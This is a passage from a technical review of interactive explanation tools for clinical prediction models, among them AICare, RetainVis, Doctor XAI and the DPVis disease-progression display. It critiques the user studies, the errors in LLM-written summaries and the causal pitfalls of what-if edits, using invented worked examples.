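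These plots can reveal odd behaviour. The predicted need for intensive care fell with age, although older patients usually have worse sepsis. Zilker and colleagues suggest that the patients were unusually old or that the hospital had special rules for them. The white blood cell count also had a large effect before anyone had measured it, perhaps because the software stores a missing value as zero and the network treats it as a very low count. This is harder for a clinician to notice because the plots show rescaled values such as 0.51 instead of counts in the laboratory's units. In interviews, clinicians liked the plots and said they preferred simple ones because they usually have to act quickly.

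### AICare's four views

AICare, from *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, predicts death within a year for people on long-term dialysis and spontaneous birth before 37 weeks for women pregnant with twins. In early interviews, clinicians rejected a single risk score because it did not show how the disease had developed.

The screen has four parts:

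- **Risk trajectory.** A line shows the predicted risk at every visit, with the most important measurements drawn over it. Pointing at a visit shows the exact risk and values. Larger markers mean greater importance.
- **Factor list.** A searchable list gives the latest value, unit and importance of every variable. Selecting one adds its history to the trajectory, so the clinician can see whether, for example, albumin fell as the risk rose.
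- **Written summary.** A language model names the key factors, describes the risk and gives advice.
- **Cohort view.** Plots based on 100 randomly chosen samples show how a variable's value relates to its importance and to the predicted risk.

The network has a separate channel for each variable, which uses gated recurrent units like those in Doctor AI. An attention layer then mixes information between the variables before a final attention layer sets their importance. Because of this mixing, the importance scores, unlike RETAIN's contribution scores, don't split the prediction exactly. They also range only from 0 to 1, so a large marker on albumin shows that albumin mattered, but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

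Like RetainEX, the network processes the visits forwards and backwards. Unless the software reruns it on the record as it stood at each visit, the risk drawn for March could depend on a blood test from June. The line would then appear to show what the model would have predicted at the time, even though it was calculated using later data.

In cross-validation, the AUROC was 0.898 for death and 0.740 for preterm birth.

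### Testing AICare with 16 participants

The participants were 11 physicians, two nurses, two medical students and an intern from three hospital departments. Each assessed ten real past cases from their own specialty, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the record. Nine started with AICare and seven with the static summary. For each case, participants chose one of four risk levels and rated their confidence.

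| Measure | With AICare | Without | p | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, 0–100 | 41.6 | 47.5 | .023 | 16 |
| Confidence, 1–5 | 3.71 | 3.29 | .018 | 16 |
| Time per case | 117.7 s | 113.3 s | .774 | 12 |
| Correct assessments | 72.5% | 62.5% | .619 | 8 |

Participants found the work easier and felt more confident, but their speed and accuracy did not change significantly. Eight participants at one hospital each assessed five cases per condition, so the difference in accuracy is 29 correct answers out of 40 against 25. A real improvement of this size would matter to patients, but the study was too small to detect it reliably.

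The model alone was right in eight of the ten cases used for the accuracy comparison, slightly more often than the participants who used it. The paper lists five deaths among these cases, but the model's reported sensitivity of 66.7% is possible with three deaths and not with five, so the actual number is unclear. If there were three, someone who rated every patient low-risk would have been right 70% of the time.

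Higher confidence without a clear gain in accuracy is not necessarily good. Participants may have been more confident because they had checked their reasoning against the data, as the researchers suggest, but they could equally have been reassured because the computer's output matched their own judgment.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of explaining a prediction from the effect of providing one. The static summary had no predictions or interactive charts, so participants who switched to AICare gained trend lines, a predicted risk, importance scores and written advice all at once. The lower workload might come entirely from seeing laboratory results as a line instead of a table. One resident called the risk trend intuitive and tables hard work.

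Participants rated the trajectory most useful, at 83 out of 100, and the cohort view least useful, at 77. Several found the trajectory messy when it showed many measurements at once. One obstetrician thought engineers would use the cohort view more than clinicians would.

### Did senior clinicians check more?

Screen recordings from 12 participants suggest that senior and junior clinicians used AICare differently. Seniors pointed at the risk curve more often (an average of 2.13 times, compared with 0.60 for juniors), paged through the factor list more (2.04 vs. 0.93), and moved more between the history and the current values (1.69 vs. 0.40). All three differences were statistically significant. Seniors took longer with AICare than without it, while juniors were faster, but neither difference was significant.

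The researchers conclude that seniors were testing the model's reasoning, while juniors used the display to organise their own thinking. This fits what Cheng and colleagues saw with VBridge, where senior clinicians preferred to read the record and form an opinion before looking at the prediction. But pointing at a curve can also mean someone is struggling to read it, and one senior physician complained about cluttered charts.

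The recordings also included only three juniors, and it isn't clear how the researchers chose them. They define juniors as having up to five years of experience. They report results for three juniors at the hospital that supplied the accuracy results, but only one of the eight participants there fits that definition. They may have used job titles instead.

With AICare, correct answers rose from 14 to 20 out of 25 among the doctors the paper classed as senior, and fell from 11 to 9 out of 15 among those it classed as junior. Neither change was statistically significant. The same pattern in a larger study would be worrying, because these systems are often proposed for junior doctors.

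### What a written summary adds

With a chart, users have to work out what a group of scores means together. A text summary can explain this in ordinary clinical language and takes less time to read than a list of 40 variables. One obstetrician described AICare's text as a "quick consult note". A chief physician called it "boilerplate", and another obstetrician wanted the risk at specific weeks of pregnancy instead of general advice.

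Turning importance scores into sentences also requires information that the scores may not contain. A useful sentence tells the physician whether albumin is too low and whether that raises the predicted risk, but neither can be read from "Albumin: 18% importance". AICare's importance scores have no sign, so the language model has to infer the direction of the effect from the patient's values and general medical knowledge. This inference may be medically correct but wrong about how the prediction model used the value.

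The instructions to AICare's language model make this more likely. They provide the predicted risk, the importance scores and the values from the last visit, then request a detailed analysis of the patient's physiological state, as if from an experienced clinician. This encourages the language model to add its own reasons, which the reader can't distinguish from those of the prediction model. The summary is also supposed to describe how the risk has changed, but the instructions include only one risk value and no earlier visits. They also forbid specific numbers, which makes mistakes harder to notice. A clinician can quickly check "albumin is 28 g/L", but "nutritional markers are concerning" could refer to several variables.

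In one case in the study, the text mistakenly presented digestive system disease as a risk factor for a patient whose record showed none. The importance score may still have been correct, because the absence of a disease can matter by lowering the predicted risk. The language model may have received a variable called "digestive system disease" with a high importance score and written as if the patient had the disease. The physician who noticed the contradiction said doctors could not trust such a conclusion.

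### Errors of rank, direction and value

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) sorts a summary's disagreements with a SHAP table into three types. A rank error puts the features in the wrong order of importance, a sign error reverses the direction of an effect, and a value error misstates the patient's data. One generated text about a student contained all three. It swapped the importance of two features, said that the student's weekend drinking raised the prediction when it actually lowered it, and gave the score for going out as 5 instead of 4.

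Sign errors are probably the most dangerous in medicine because the wrong summary can sound more plausible than the correct one. Suppose a model gives valve disease a score of +0.9, hypertension +0.3 and the heart drug bisoprolol +0.2. A summary might read, "Valve disease and hypertension raise the risk, while treatment with bisoprolol offers some protection." A cardiologist would find nothing strange in this, but bisoprolol actually raised the predicted risk, and the summary hides model behaviour that an explanation should reveal.

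Plausible errors also occur with real data. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) asked five language models to explain unfavourable decisions about credit, education and employment. Certain feature values led the language models to write plausible but false statements. These values were more common in some social groups, so the explanations for those groups were less accurate. Using a more faithful language model removed this difference.

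Besides the problems with accuracy, some groups received less explanation or a more negative description when the instructions included protected characteristics such as sex or race. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that leaving these characteristics out mostly removed the differences, but doing so would be hard in medicine, where an explanation may make no sense without the patient's age or sex.

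Software can catch many of these errors before anyone reads the text. In He and Martens' system, one language model writes the summary and another extracts the rank, direction and value the summary gives for each feature. An ordinary program then compares these with the SHAP table and sends back any errors for correction. With the best combination of design and language model, three rounds reduced the number of summaries with errors by 90%. The tests used general tabular data, not hospital records.

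The check covers only what is in the table, so it would not catch an invented medical reason for a correct score, such as "albumin raised the risk because the patient is malnourished" when the real cause is kidney disease. It is also reliable only if the SHAP scores are faithful to the prediction model. It could not be used to check directions in AICare, whose importance scores don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk.

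### Letting the language model run the calculations

*Redefining digital health interfaces with large language models* (Imrie, Rauba and van der Schaar, 2025) describes an interface in which a language model can use other programs. When a clinician asks why a patient's risk of heart disease is high, the language model runs SHAP on the prediction model and reports the result. It can also rerun the risk calculation with a changed value or look up a clinical guideline. A "source" function shows which program the language model used and with what input, so the clinician can check whether an answer came from a calculation.

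GPT-4 correctly answered 126 of 127 questions about heart disease risk scores with these tools and 56 without them. The comparison is somewhat unfair because 30 of the questions required a calculation that GPT-4 could not run alone. On the other 97 questions, it answered 96 correctly with the tools and 56 without them. When GPT-4 was asked without the tools which variables a particular risk score uses, nine out of ten answers included variables that the score doesn't use. Imrie and colleagues tested whether the answers were correct but did not test whether clinicians made better decisions with them.

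AICare's designers suggest linking each statement in the summary to the data behind it. Clicking "albumin has been falling" could highlight the albumin curve, much as VBridge links a feature to its readings. A designer may not need a language model to describe the scores, because a fixed template can turn the table into "Valve disease raised the predicted risk the most; the patient's bisoprolol prescription also raised it slightly." The wording is repetitive, but it always matches the direction of the score.

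## Letting the clinician change the record or correct the model

VBridge lets a clinician replace an abnormal value with a normal one and see the new prediction. Unlike VBridge, RetainVis lets users rewrite a patient's history and correct the weight that the model gives to a diagnosis. Kwon and colleagues built the interface around the RetainEX model for physicians, other health professionals and medical researchers. People who tried DPVis, a display of disease progression, also wanted to steer the model.

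### Five views, from all patients to one visit

| View | What it shows | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | A map with one dot per patient, plus charts of sex, age, average predicted risk and the three codes that contribute most | Draw a line around a group of dots, or filter by age, sex or code |
| Patient Summary | The average contributions of nine codes over time in the selected group | Sort the patients by the contribution of one code |
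| Patient List | A row for each patient with a box for each visit, red if the visit raised the risk and blue if it lowered it | Pick out a patient with an unusual pattern |
| Patient Details | One patient's predicted risk after each visit, with a symbol for every code, placed higher the more it contributed | Point at a visit to see the scores as they stood then |
| Patient Editor | The same patient's visits in date order, with the codes listed under each | Add or remove codes, move visits, or ask for a code to count more |

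To draw the map, the software adds up each code's contribution scores over all of a patient's visits. This gives 1,400 numbers per patient, and a method called t-SNE places patients with similar numbers close together. Neighbours on the map therefore have similar explanations for their predictions, but their illnesses may differ. Reducing 1,400 numbers to two dimensions distorts distances, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. Users can avoid this by choosing their own axes, such as the contributions of hypertension and diabetes.

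The software calculates each point on the risk line in Patient Details by running the network only on visits up to that date, so a blood test in June cannot affect the risk drawn for March. This avoids the possible problem with AICare's risk trajectory.

### Editing the patient or retraining the model

A what-if edit doesn't change the model. If the user removes a code, the software changes a 1 to a 0 in that visit's vector and runs RetainEX again. If the user moves a visit, the software recalculates the time since the previous visit before running RetainEX again. In both cases, it then draws the new risks and scores over the old ones.

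Retraining changes the model itself. The user selects codes that should count more or less, and the software adjusts RetainEX's second embedding grid, which affects the contribution scores but not the attention weights. It tries to reduce

L = exp(−s_pos + s_neg)

where s_pos is the sum of the contribution scores that the user wants to increase, and s_neg is the sum of those the user wants to decrease. The software takes 10 to 20 steps of gradient descent, which together last less than a second.

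This formula does not include patients' outcomes. It has no minimum, because L keeps falling as long as the selected scores keep moving in the requested direction. How far the risk moves therefore depends on when the software stops.

The invented record with hypertension at two visits and aspirin at the second shows what happens. Suppose the user asks for hypertension to count more at the second visit. Gradient descent might move its embedding column from (1.2, 0.4) to (1.5, 0.325), with these results:

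| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hypertension, visit 1 | 0.168 | 0.215 |
| Hypertension, visit 2 | 0.616 | 0.795 |
| Aspirin, visit 2 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Predicted risk | 69% | 74% |

The score at the first visit also rises, although the user didn't ask for that, because both visits use the same column. The scores of all other patients with hypertension rise too. If a hospital applied such corrections immediately, one doctor's disagreement about one patient would change the risks that other doctors see.

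### A missed patient, from .076 to .600

Kwon and colleagues demonstrate RetainVis through Jane, a fictitious data analyst with medical expertise, who explores real records. She loads 3,724 patients who developed heart failure and circles 564 of them in one corner of the map. Their average predicted risk is .97, and coronary disease, hypertension and stroke-related disease contribute most to that prediction.

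Jane then splits the group into three. In one subgroup, a diagnosis code from Sasang medicine, a traditional Korean system that sorts people into four body types, contributes strongly to the prediction. She thinks this is worth investigating because some researchers have linked the body types to heart disease. The code could also just identify people who visit a certain kind of clinic.

The .97 is weak evidence of how well the model would do with new patients. RetainEX had trained on 40,964 patients, one in 11 of whom developed heart failure. That is exactly 3,724 people, so Jane was almost certainly looking at patients the model had trained on.

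Next she looks for failures and finds a patient with a predicted risk of only .076. The record contains hypertension, aspirin and a bilirubin test, all of which usually raise the risk. It also contains injuries to the head, leg and body in May, followed by painkillers. Jane suspects that the injuries have confused the model, and she makes several changes:

1. She removes the injuries and the related drugs.
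2. She moves the remaining visits closer together, towards the end of June.
3. She selects hypertension, bilirubin, aspirin and coronary disease, and retrains the model so that they count more.

The predicted risk rises to .600, with hypertension as the largest contribution.

This shows that the controls work, but it is very weak evidence for Jane's theory about the injuries. She knew that the patient had developed heart failure, deleted the codes that didn't fit and then increased the weight of those that did. These steps will almost always raise the predicted risk, and would probably do so even for a patient who stayed healthy. Kwon and colleagues don't report the risk between steps, so deleting the injuries may have made no difference. To test her theory, Jane could have removed only the injuries, without changing the model, for many injured patients with and without heart failure.

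A doctor using the tool before the outcome is known would have even less information to work with. The doctor could raise the predicted risk to match a suspicion, and the screen would then appear to confirm that suspicion.

### What Kwon and colleagues tested

In a separate experiment, Kwon and colleagues retrained the model on two misclassified patients, one who developed heart failure and one who didn't. Medical experts helped choose which codes should count more or less. The retrained model classified both patients correctly, and the average predicted risk in a test dataset rose from 0.812 to 0.814. The paper describes this increase as an improvement in overall performance.

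However, average predicted risk does not measure accuracy. It would also rise if the model added a little to everyone's risk, including that of healthy people. The 0.81 figure is also hard to interpret, because it would be an implausibly high average for a dataset in which one person in 11 has the disease. It may cover only patients who developed heart failure, or it may be a different measure that was mislabeled. The AUROC before and after retraining would have been more informative.

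The rest of the evaluation consists of Jane's story, comments from experts, and the accuracy tests of RetainEX, in which nobody used the interface. One expert wanted a "conversation partner" with the simplest possible results, and warned that contribution scores give doctors something else to check, which could slow their decisions. Another found parts of the display unintuitive and hard to interpret at first sight.

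Both experts would have preferred a tool that simplifies the record, picks out a few points, and gives the reasons on request. This surprised Kwon and colleagues, who had expected more information to lead to more precise diagnoses. They concluded that the full version suits researchers and that clinicians need a simpler one. They also stated that nobody had tested whether RetainVis helps users solve problems.

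### Correcting the training data

Users can also correct a model by changing the data it learns from. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) gave 70 healthcare workers, including nurses and trainees, 15 minutes to improve a model that detects diabetes. The data covered 768 women and contained obvious faults, such as zeros in place of missing measurements. Participants could drop a variable, exclude patients outside a chosen range or accept automatic corrections. The software then retrained the model and showed its new accuracy.

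One group saw charts of the training data and its faults. Another saw which variables and rules mattered most to the model, and a third saw both. The third group reached significantly higher accuracy than the other two, and 16 of its 18 members improved on the starting accuracy of 80%. This group also reported a higher workload. Trust and understanding did not differ significantly between the groups.

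Some of the gain may be luck, because participants could retrain as often as they liked and keep the version with the highest accuracy on the test data, which partly fitted the model to those patients. The researchers also excluded 22 of the 92 recruits because they left tasks unfinished or questions unanswered. If the busier dashboard made more people give up, those who remained may have been unusually capable.

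The researchers interviewed another 30 healthcare workers. Thirteen thought information about faults in the data was crucial for medical researchers but less relevant to people treating patients.

*Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) compared manual and automated changes to the data in a later experiment with 74 healthcare experts. Manual control significantly improved the model's performance without reducing trust or understanding. Unlike Jane's correction, such changes are at least checked against patients' actual outcomes.

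### Why removing a drug can lower the predicted risk

A what-if edit compares different groups of patients, although it looks like an experiment on the patient, especially when the clinician edits a treatment.

PREDICT, a model built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates the risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. For a woman who smokes, takes blood pressure drugs and has a systolic pressure of 120, it estimates a risk of 11%. If the user changes only the entry for the drugs to "no", the estimate falls to 8%. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) warn that the lower estimate is not a reason to stop the drugs. The estimate probably falls because doctors prescribed the drugs to people with earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which themselves raise the risk and which the model doesn't include.

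The invented numbers below show how a helpful drug can produce exactly these risks. Each cell gives the number of people who developed the disease.

| | Taking the drug | Not taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier severe hypertension | 96 of 800 (12%) | 32 of 200 (16%) |
| No earlier severe hypertension | 3 of 100 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Everyone | 99 of 900 (11%) | 48 of 600 (8%) |

The drug cuts the risk by a quarter in both groups. But most people who take it have a history of severe hypertension, so a model that doesn't include that history predicts a risk of 11% with the drug and 8% without it. Both predictions are accurate averages for the people they describe. They mislead only when a clinician reads the 8% as this woman's risk if she stopped taking the drug.

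The edit also leaves her blood pressure at 120. Stopping the drug would probably raise it, so the edited record describes someone with normal blood pressure who never needed treatment.

A clinician could make the same mistake with RetainVis. In RetainEX, bisoprolol made a relatively high average contribution among patients who developed heart failure. Deleting it from their records would probably lower the predicted risk for many of them, and a clinician could take the drop as advice to stop a useful drug. A more faithful explanation would not prevent the mistake, because the edit accurately shows what the model computes.

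Adding more variables to the model can help, but it can also introduce errors. For example, a British model of death from covid-19 gave smokers a lower risk than comparable non-smokers. As van Geloven and colleagues explain, the model also included lung disease, which smoking can cause, and including it may have hidden part of the harm from smoking. Because of this result, policy-makers in France almost left smokers out of measures to protect vulnerable people.

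Removing treatments from the model doesn't solve the problem either. An earlier model predicted a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma because hospitals had given such patients intensive care. Sending them home because of that prediction would have deprived them of the care that lowered their risk.

A what-if edit estimates a treatment's effect only if the model's other variables account for every important reason why some patients received the treatment and others didn't. Those variables must not include consequences of the treatment, and the way patients entered the dataset must not create a false association. Developers usually choose variables for accuracy, which doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. Van Geloven and colleagues therefore want models that estimate the risk under each treatment option, using randomised trials or methods designed to estimate causal effects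 from ordinary records.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) describes a way to do this that keeps an existing type of model. An ordinary prediction model supplies the patient's baseline risk, and a separate component uses estimates of causal effects to adjust it for a proposed treatment or a change in a risk factor. If the drug in the invented example cuts risk by a quarter, a woman whose risk is 11% with it would have a risk of about 15% without it. An interface could use this kind of calculation for treatments and keep ordinary what-if edits for finding out which changes to the record affect the prediction. It could label those edits "prediction for a patient with this record", which is harder to mistake for advice than "risk if stopped".

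### When the software suggests the change

The clinician chooses the change in a what-if edit, whereas the software finds it in a counterfactual. A directive explanation is a recommendation about what the user should do to get a better outcome, and it can be based on a counterfactual.

*Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya and Stiglic, 2023) describes a dashboard that combines all of these. Its logistic regression model used records from five primary care institutions in Slovenia. The dashboard's recommendations come from DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. Without constraints, such programs may suggest impossible changes, such as making a patient 30 years younger, so the designers allowed changes only to things a patient can influence, such as weight, waist size and physical activity. They also set limits on the values and replaced numbers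 with advice. For example, the dashboard recommends 30 minutes of exercise a day instead of showing "physical activity: low to moderate".

Each recommendation has an estimated reduction in risk and a label, "easy" or "difficult". For a measurement, "easy" means a change of no more than 10%, so reducing a body mass index from 33 to 30 would count as easy, though few patients would find it so. The estimated reduction is only a change in the model's output, so it has the same causal problem as a what-if edit, even though "exercise daily" is sensible advice for other reasons.

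Eleven healthcare professionals first tried a clickable mock-up in individual interviews. They preferred the patient summary, which shows each measurement beside its recommended range and the values of other patients. When suggesting what a patient should do, they relied more on this summary and their own knowledge than on the recommendations. One said that a recommendation like this "would be too general for one patient". They also wanted information about diet and current drugs. Six of the 11 didn't find out how to change the blood sugar value and see the new risk, so the designers added icons to mark what users could edit.

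The working version went to 45 healthcare professionals and 51 people with diabetes, in an online study:

| | Professionals | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested suitable actions | 45 of 45 | 45 of 51 |
| Compared a patient with others correctly | 33 of 45 | 33 of 51 |
| Would always trust the patient summary | 69% | 78% |
| Would always trust the recommendations | 58% | 67% |

Almost a third of the professionals suggested suitable actions but did not justify them sufficiently. Patients used the recommendations more than professionals did, mainly for quick suggestions. They used the summary for detail. Forty-four professionals were positive about using the dashboard in consultations.

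These results don't show that directive explanations work better than counterfactuals or no explanation, because every participant saw all the components together. Bhattacharya and Stiglic acknowledge that the strengths of one component may have hidden the weaknesses of another. The favourite component marks values outside the recommended range in red, whether or not they had much weight in the prediction, so it doesn't explain the model. Participants who justified a high risk by pointing to a red blood sugar value gave a sound medical reason, but they could have given it without a prediction.

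In *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), experts reviewed counterfactuals, which show how a heart tracing would have to change for the model to predict a different diagnosis. They preferred to choose the alternative diagnoses relevant to the case rather than see a counterfactual for every possible one. The paper also distinguishes validity, meaning that the change alters the prediction, from clinical plausibility, because a counterfactual can have either without the other.

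Clinicians could also ask for these explanations in ordinary language. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compares a chat assistant with a dashboard that has what-if sliders. Both use the same model, SHAP scores and counterfactuals, so the comparison isolates the style of interaction better than most. But the analysis includes only five of the ten people recruited, among them a radiotherapist and several students, which is far too few to show which interface is better.

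### An explanation that opens in steps

RetainVis's experts wanted to see a few points of attention first and the reasons only on request. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023) reached a similar design in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*, after their first version showed everything at once.

The program Doctor XAI explains the output of Doctor AI, a recurrent neural network that predicts a patient's diagnoses at the next visit. It generates artificial patients similar to the real one, runs Doctor AI on them and fits a small decision tree to the results. The real patient's path through the tree becomes a rule, which the program turns into a sentence.

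That last step loses some precision. In one rule, a diagnosis counts 0.5 if it appeared at the last visit and 0.25 if it appeared at the visit before, and hardened coronary arteries must score above 0.375. In the sentence, this becomes a doctor diagnosing the condition "at least once in the last two visits". A patient diagnosed only at the earlier visit would fit that description, even though their score of 0.25 is too low to satisfy the rule.

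The first version drew every diagnosis as a dot on a timeline, with the sentence alongside. Blue dots marked diagnoses that supported the prediction, and yellow dots marked absent diagnoses that would have changed it.

Panigutti and colleagues tested this version online with 41 healthcare workers: 11 doctors, 26 nurses and four others. Each participant estimated the chance that a patient would soon have a heart attack, saw Doctor AI's prediction and then gave a second estimate. They did this for two similar patients, once with an explanation and once without. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the prediction:

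weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

The prediction always counted as 100%, so someone who moved from 40% to 60% covered 20 of a possible 60 points, a weight of 0.33. The median weight was 0.33 with the explanation and 0.12 without it (p = .003). Stated trust, confidence and willingness to use the system did not differ significantly.

The explanation changed people's behavior but not what they said about the system. However, the researchers chose only patients for whom Doctor AI was right, so we can't tell from the study whether the explanation improved people's judgment or just made them more willing to follow the computer.

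Almost all participants preferred having the explanation, but many complained about it. One said it made the decision "lengthy and arduous", and others found the diagnosis codes confusing. The display still changed their estimates, which is slightly worrying given that people struggled to understand it.

In the redesigned version, a doctor first sees a list of patients with their risks. One click opens a patient's basic details, and another opens the explanation as a sentence without codes. The doctor can then ask for a timeline of the relevant diagnoses, and then the full history. The codes appear only when the doctor points at a dot.

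Ten members of the research team, none with a medical background, judged the new version easier to use than the old one, though one found the terminology too technical. Participants in the online study had asked how reliable the predictions were, but the new version still can't show this because the underlying system provides no measure of uncertainty.

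## Showing disease progression as movement between hidden states

The interfaces described so far explain a predicted risk. Clinical researchers often have other questions, such as whether all patients reach a disease by the same route and how long each step takes. Kwon, Anand and colleagues designed *DPVis* (2019; final journal version 2021), a display for these questions, with type 1 diabetes researchers.

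Unlike RetainVis, which Kwon also led, DPVis displays the output of a hidden Markov model (HMM) instead of a neural network. In an HMM, a patient moves between a few states that nobody observes directly.

### States, transitions and emissions

A hidden Markov model consists of three sets of probabilities. Starting probabilities give the chance that a patient is in each state at the first visit. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one state to another by the next visit, and emission probabilities give the chance of each test result in each state.

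Researchers choose the number of states and the measurements. Training then finds the probabilities that best fit the patients' records, without using their diagnoses. The states are identified only by number at first, so researchers work out what each one means from its emission probabilities.

Researchers can also forbid a transition by fixing its probability at zero. For diseases that cause permanent damage, they often forbid all backward moves. The diabetes model in DPVis uses a stricter rule, called a forward chain. Patients can start in any state, but a patient in state 4, for example, can only stay there or move to state 5.

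The diabetes model has 11 states and needs about 50 numbers: 33 emission probabilities, ten transition rates and ten starting probabilities (the eleventh follows from the others). The recurrent network in Doctor AI needs millions. Each number in the HMM also has a meaning that a doctor can question, such as "86% of insulin antibody tests are positive in state 4". An HMM is therefore a readable alternative to a deep network, not an explanation of one.

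The simplicity comes from the strong assumption that a patient's next state depends only on the current state, not on how long the patient has been in it or which states came before.

### Updating the probabilities after one test

In this invented example, a disease has three states: healthy, early and late. Before the visit, the model gives a patient a 70% chance of being healthy and a 30% chance of being in the early state. These are the transition probabilities for one year and the chance of a positive antibody test in each state:

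| From | To healthy | To early | To late | Positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Early | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Late | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

The zeros below the diagonal forbid backward moves. A year later, the patient tests positive. The model first accounts for the year that has passed, then multiplies each probability by the chance of a positive test in that state:

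| State | Before | After one year | Times chance of a positive test | Divided by 0.301 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.028 | 0.09 |
| Early | 0.3 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 | 0.246 | 0.82 |
| Late | 0 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.027 | 0.09 |

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1. According to these posterior probabilities, the patient is most likely in the early state. If the patient had missed the test, the model would have stopped at the third column, so missing results need no special treatment.

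Suppose the patient tests negative a year after that. The same calculation gives 0.18 for healthy, 0.77 for early and 0.04 for late. The early state is still the most likely, because 40% of tests in that state are negative. The probability of being healthy has doubled because the negative result makes it more likely that the earlier positive was a false alarm. Patients can't move backwards in this model, but someone who saw only the two sets of probabilities could easily mistake the change for recovery.

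### Visits at irregular intervals

The example assumes one visit a year. In the diabetes studies, the average gap between visits was 0.8 years with a standard deviation of 0.94, so some children came back within weeks and others after years. A continuous-time HMM replaces the fixed transition probabilities with rates. The chance of remaining in a state for t years is e^(−qt), where q is the rate of leaving it.

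A 0.8 chance of staying healthy for one year corresponds to a rate of leaving the healthy state of about 0.22 per year. At that rate, the chance of staying healthy is 0.89 for six months and 0.64 for two years, and the average time in the healthy state is 1/0.22, or about four and a half years. Patients still can't skip a state, but they can pass through one between visits. With the rates in this example, a healthy patient has about a 1% chance of reaching the late state within a year.

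### What DPVis shows

DPVis needs a trained HMM and a table with one row per visit. Its main views are linked, so a filter in one changes the others.

| View | What it shows | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matrix | One column per state and one row per variable, with the average value in each cell coloured from blue (low) to red (high) | Work out what each state means, and switch to histograms that also show missing values |
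| Pathway waterfall | A dot for every visit, placed by age and state, with lines joining each patient's visits | See when patients change state, and select those who did so before a certain age |
| State-sequence finder | A canvas with a circle for each state | Draw a sequence and search for the patients who followed it |
| Subgroup list | The groups saved so far and the filters that define them | Rename, compare and export groups |

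One participant compared the waterfall in DPVis to "Mardi Gras beads hanging on the wall". The waterfall shows individual patients, but it becomes cluttered if there are too many visits. DPVis therefore also offers summaries, such as a flow diagram in which the width of each band shows how many patients moved between two states.

Users can search for quite specific patterns with the sequence finder. In one example, the user looks for patients who were in state 8 at their first visit, before the age of 80 months, and in state 10 at their last visit, after the age of 120 months. The user also requires a posterior probability of at least 0.75 for both states, which removes patients whose states are uncertain.

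A separate list shows each patient's visits as dots, which the user can turn into pie charts of the posterior probability of each state. One child developed antibodies and diabetes at the same visit, before the age of one, and the last two pie charts had slices for all 11 states. The training data contained few such cases, and a single coloured dot would not have shown the model's uncertainty.

### Three pathways to type 1 diabetes

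In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. Long before symptoms appear, a blood test can usually find autoantibodies, which are antibodies against the body's own tissue. The HMM used positive or negative results for three of them: IAA, which targets insulin, and GADA and IA-2A, which target other proteins in the same cells.

Kwon and colleagues analysed 559 people from studies in Finland, Sweden and the United States that had followed children at high risk from around birth. All 559 developed type 1 diabetes. The waterfall showed three separate groups:

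| Pathway | States | Typical order | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple antibodies first | 0–2 | None, then several together, then mainly IA-2A | 221 |
| IAA first | 3–7 | None, then IAA, IA-2A and GADA, then loss of IAA | 224 |
| GADA first | 8–10 | None, then GADA, then GADA and IA-2A | 104 |

The other ten people switched pathways. People on the IAA-first pathway tended to develop both antibodies and diabetes younger than the group as a whole.

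The states are less clear-cut than their names. In state 4, the first antibody-positive state on the IAA-first pathway, 86% of tests for IAA and 58% of tests for GADA were positive. Many children in this state therefore had both antibodies, and the researchers noted that a finer model might split it.

"Multiple antibodies first" may also partly reflect the timing of visits. The review *Viruses and Type 1 Diabetes* reports that these antibodies typically appear one after another. If a child develops IAA in March and GADA in June but has blood tests only in January and December, the record will show both appearing together.

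### One chain, not three

The three pathways also depend on the forward-chain rule, which makes the model a single chain from state 0 to state 10 with no branches. A child in state 0 can move only to state 1, where several antibodies are common, so the model needs a second antibody-free state for children who develop IAA first and a third for those who develop GADA first. These three states (0, 3 and 8) look almost the same in the feature matrix.

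A model that allowed branching could have one healthy state that leads to three pathways. The waterfall would then show children starting together and separating when antibodies appeared, which suggests a different theory of the disease. With three healthy states, children seem to be on separate pathways from birth. Antibody results alone can't show which theory is right, because most children have no antibodies at first in either case.

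The software assigns states by finding the most probable sequence for the whole record, so a test at age six can determine whether a visit at age one belongs to state 0, 3 or 8. The posterior probabilities in the pie charts are based only on the current and earlier visits. A doctor seeing a healthy one-year-old has only this information, and often couldn't tell which pathway the child is on.

### How the number of states affects the pathways

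To choose the number of states, Kwon, Achenbach and colleagues (2020) trained 1,900 models in *Modeling Disease Progression Trajectories from Longitudinal Observational Data*. They tried every number from 2 to 20, using ten random splits of the patients and ten random starting points for each split. They then calculated each model's likelihood, the probability it gives to the records of patients left out of training.

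More states usually raise the likelihood, but the gains became smaller at around 9 to 11. The researchers also used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises complexity:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters the model learns, n is the number of observations and L is the likelihood. A lower BIC is better, and it levelled off at around 11 to 13 states. The team chose 11 as a compromise between fit and simplicity, which is reasonable, but the data did not clearly favour 11 over 12 or 13.

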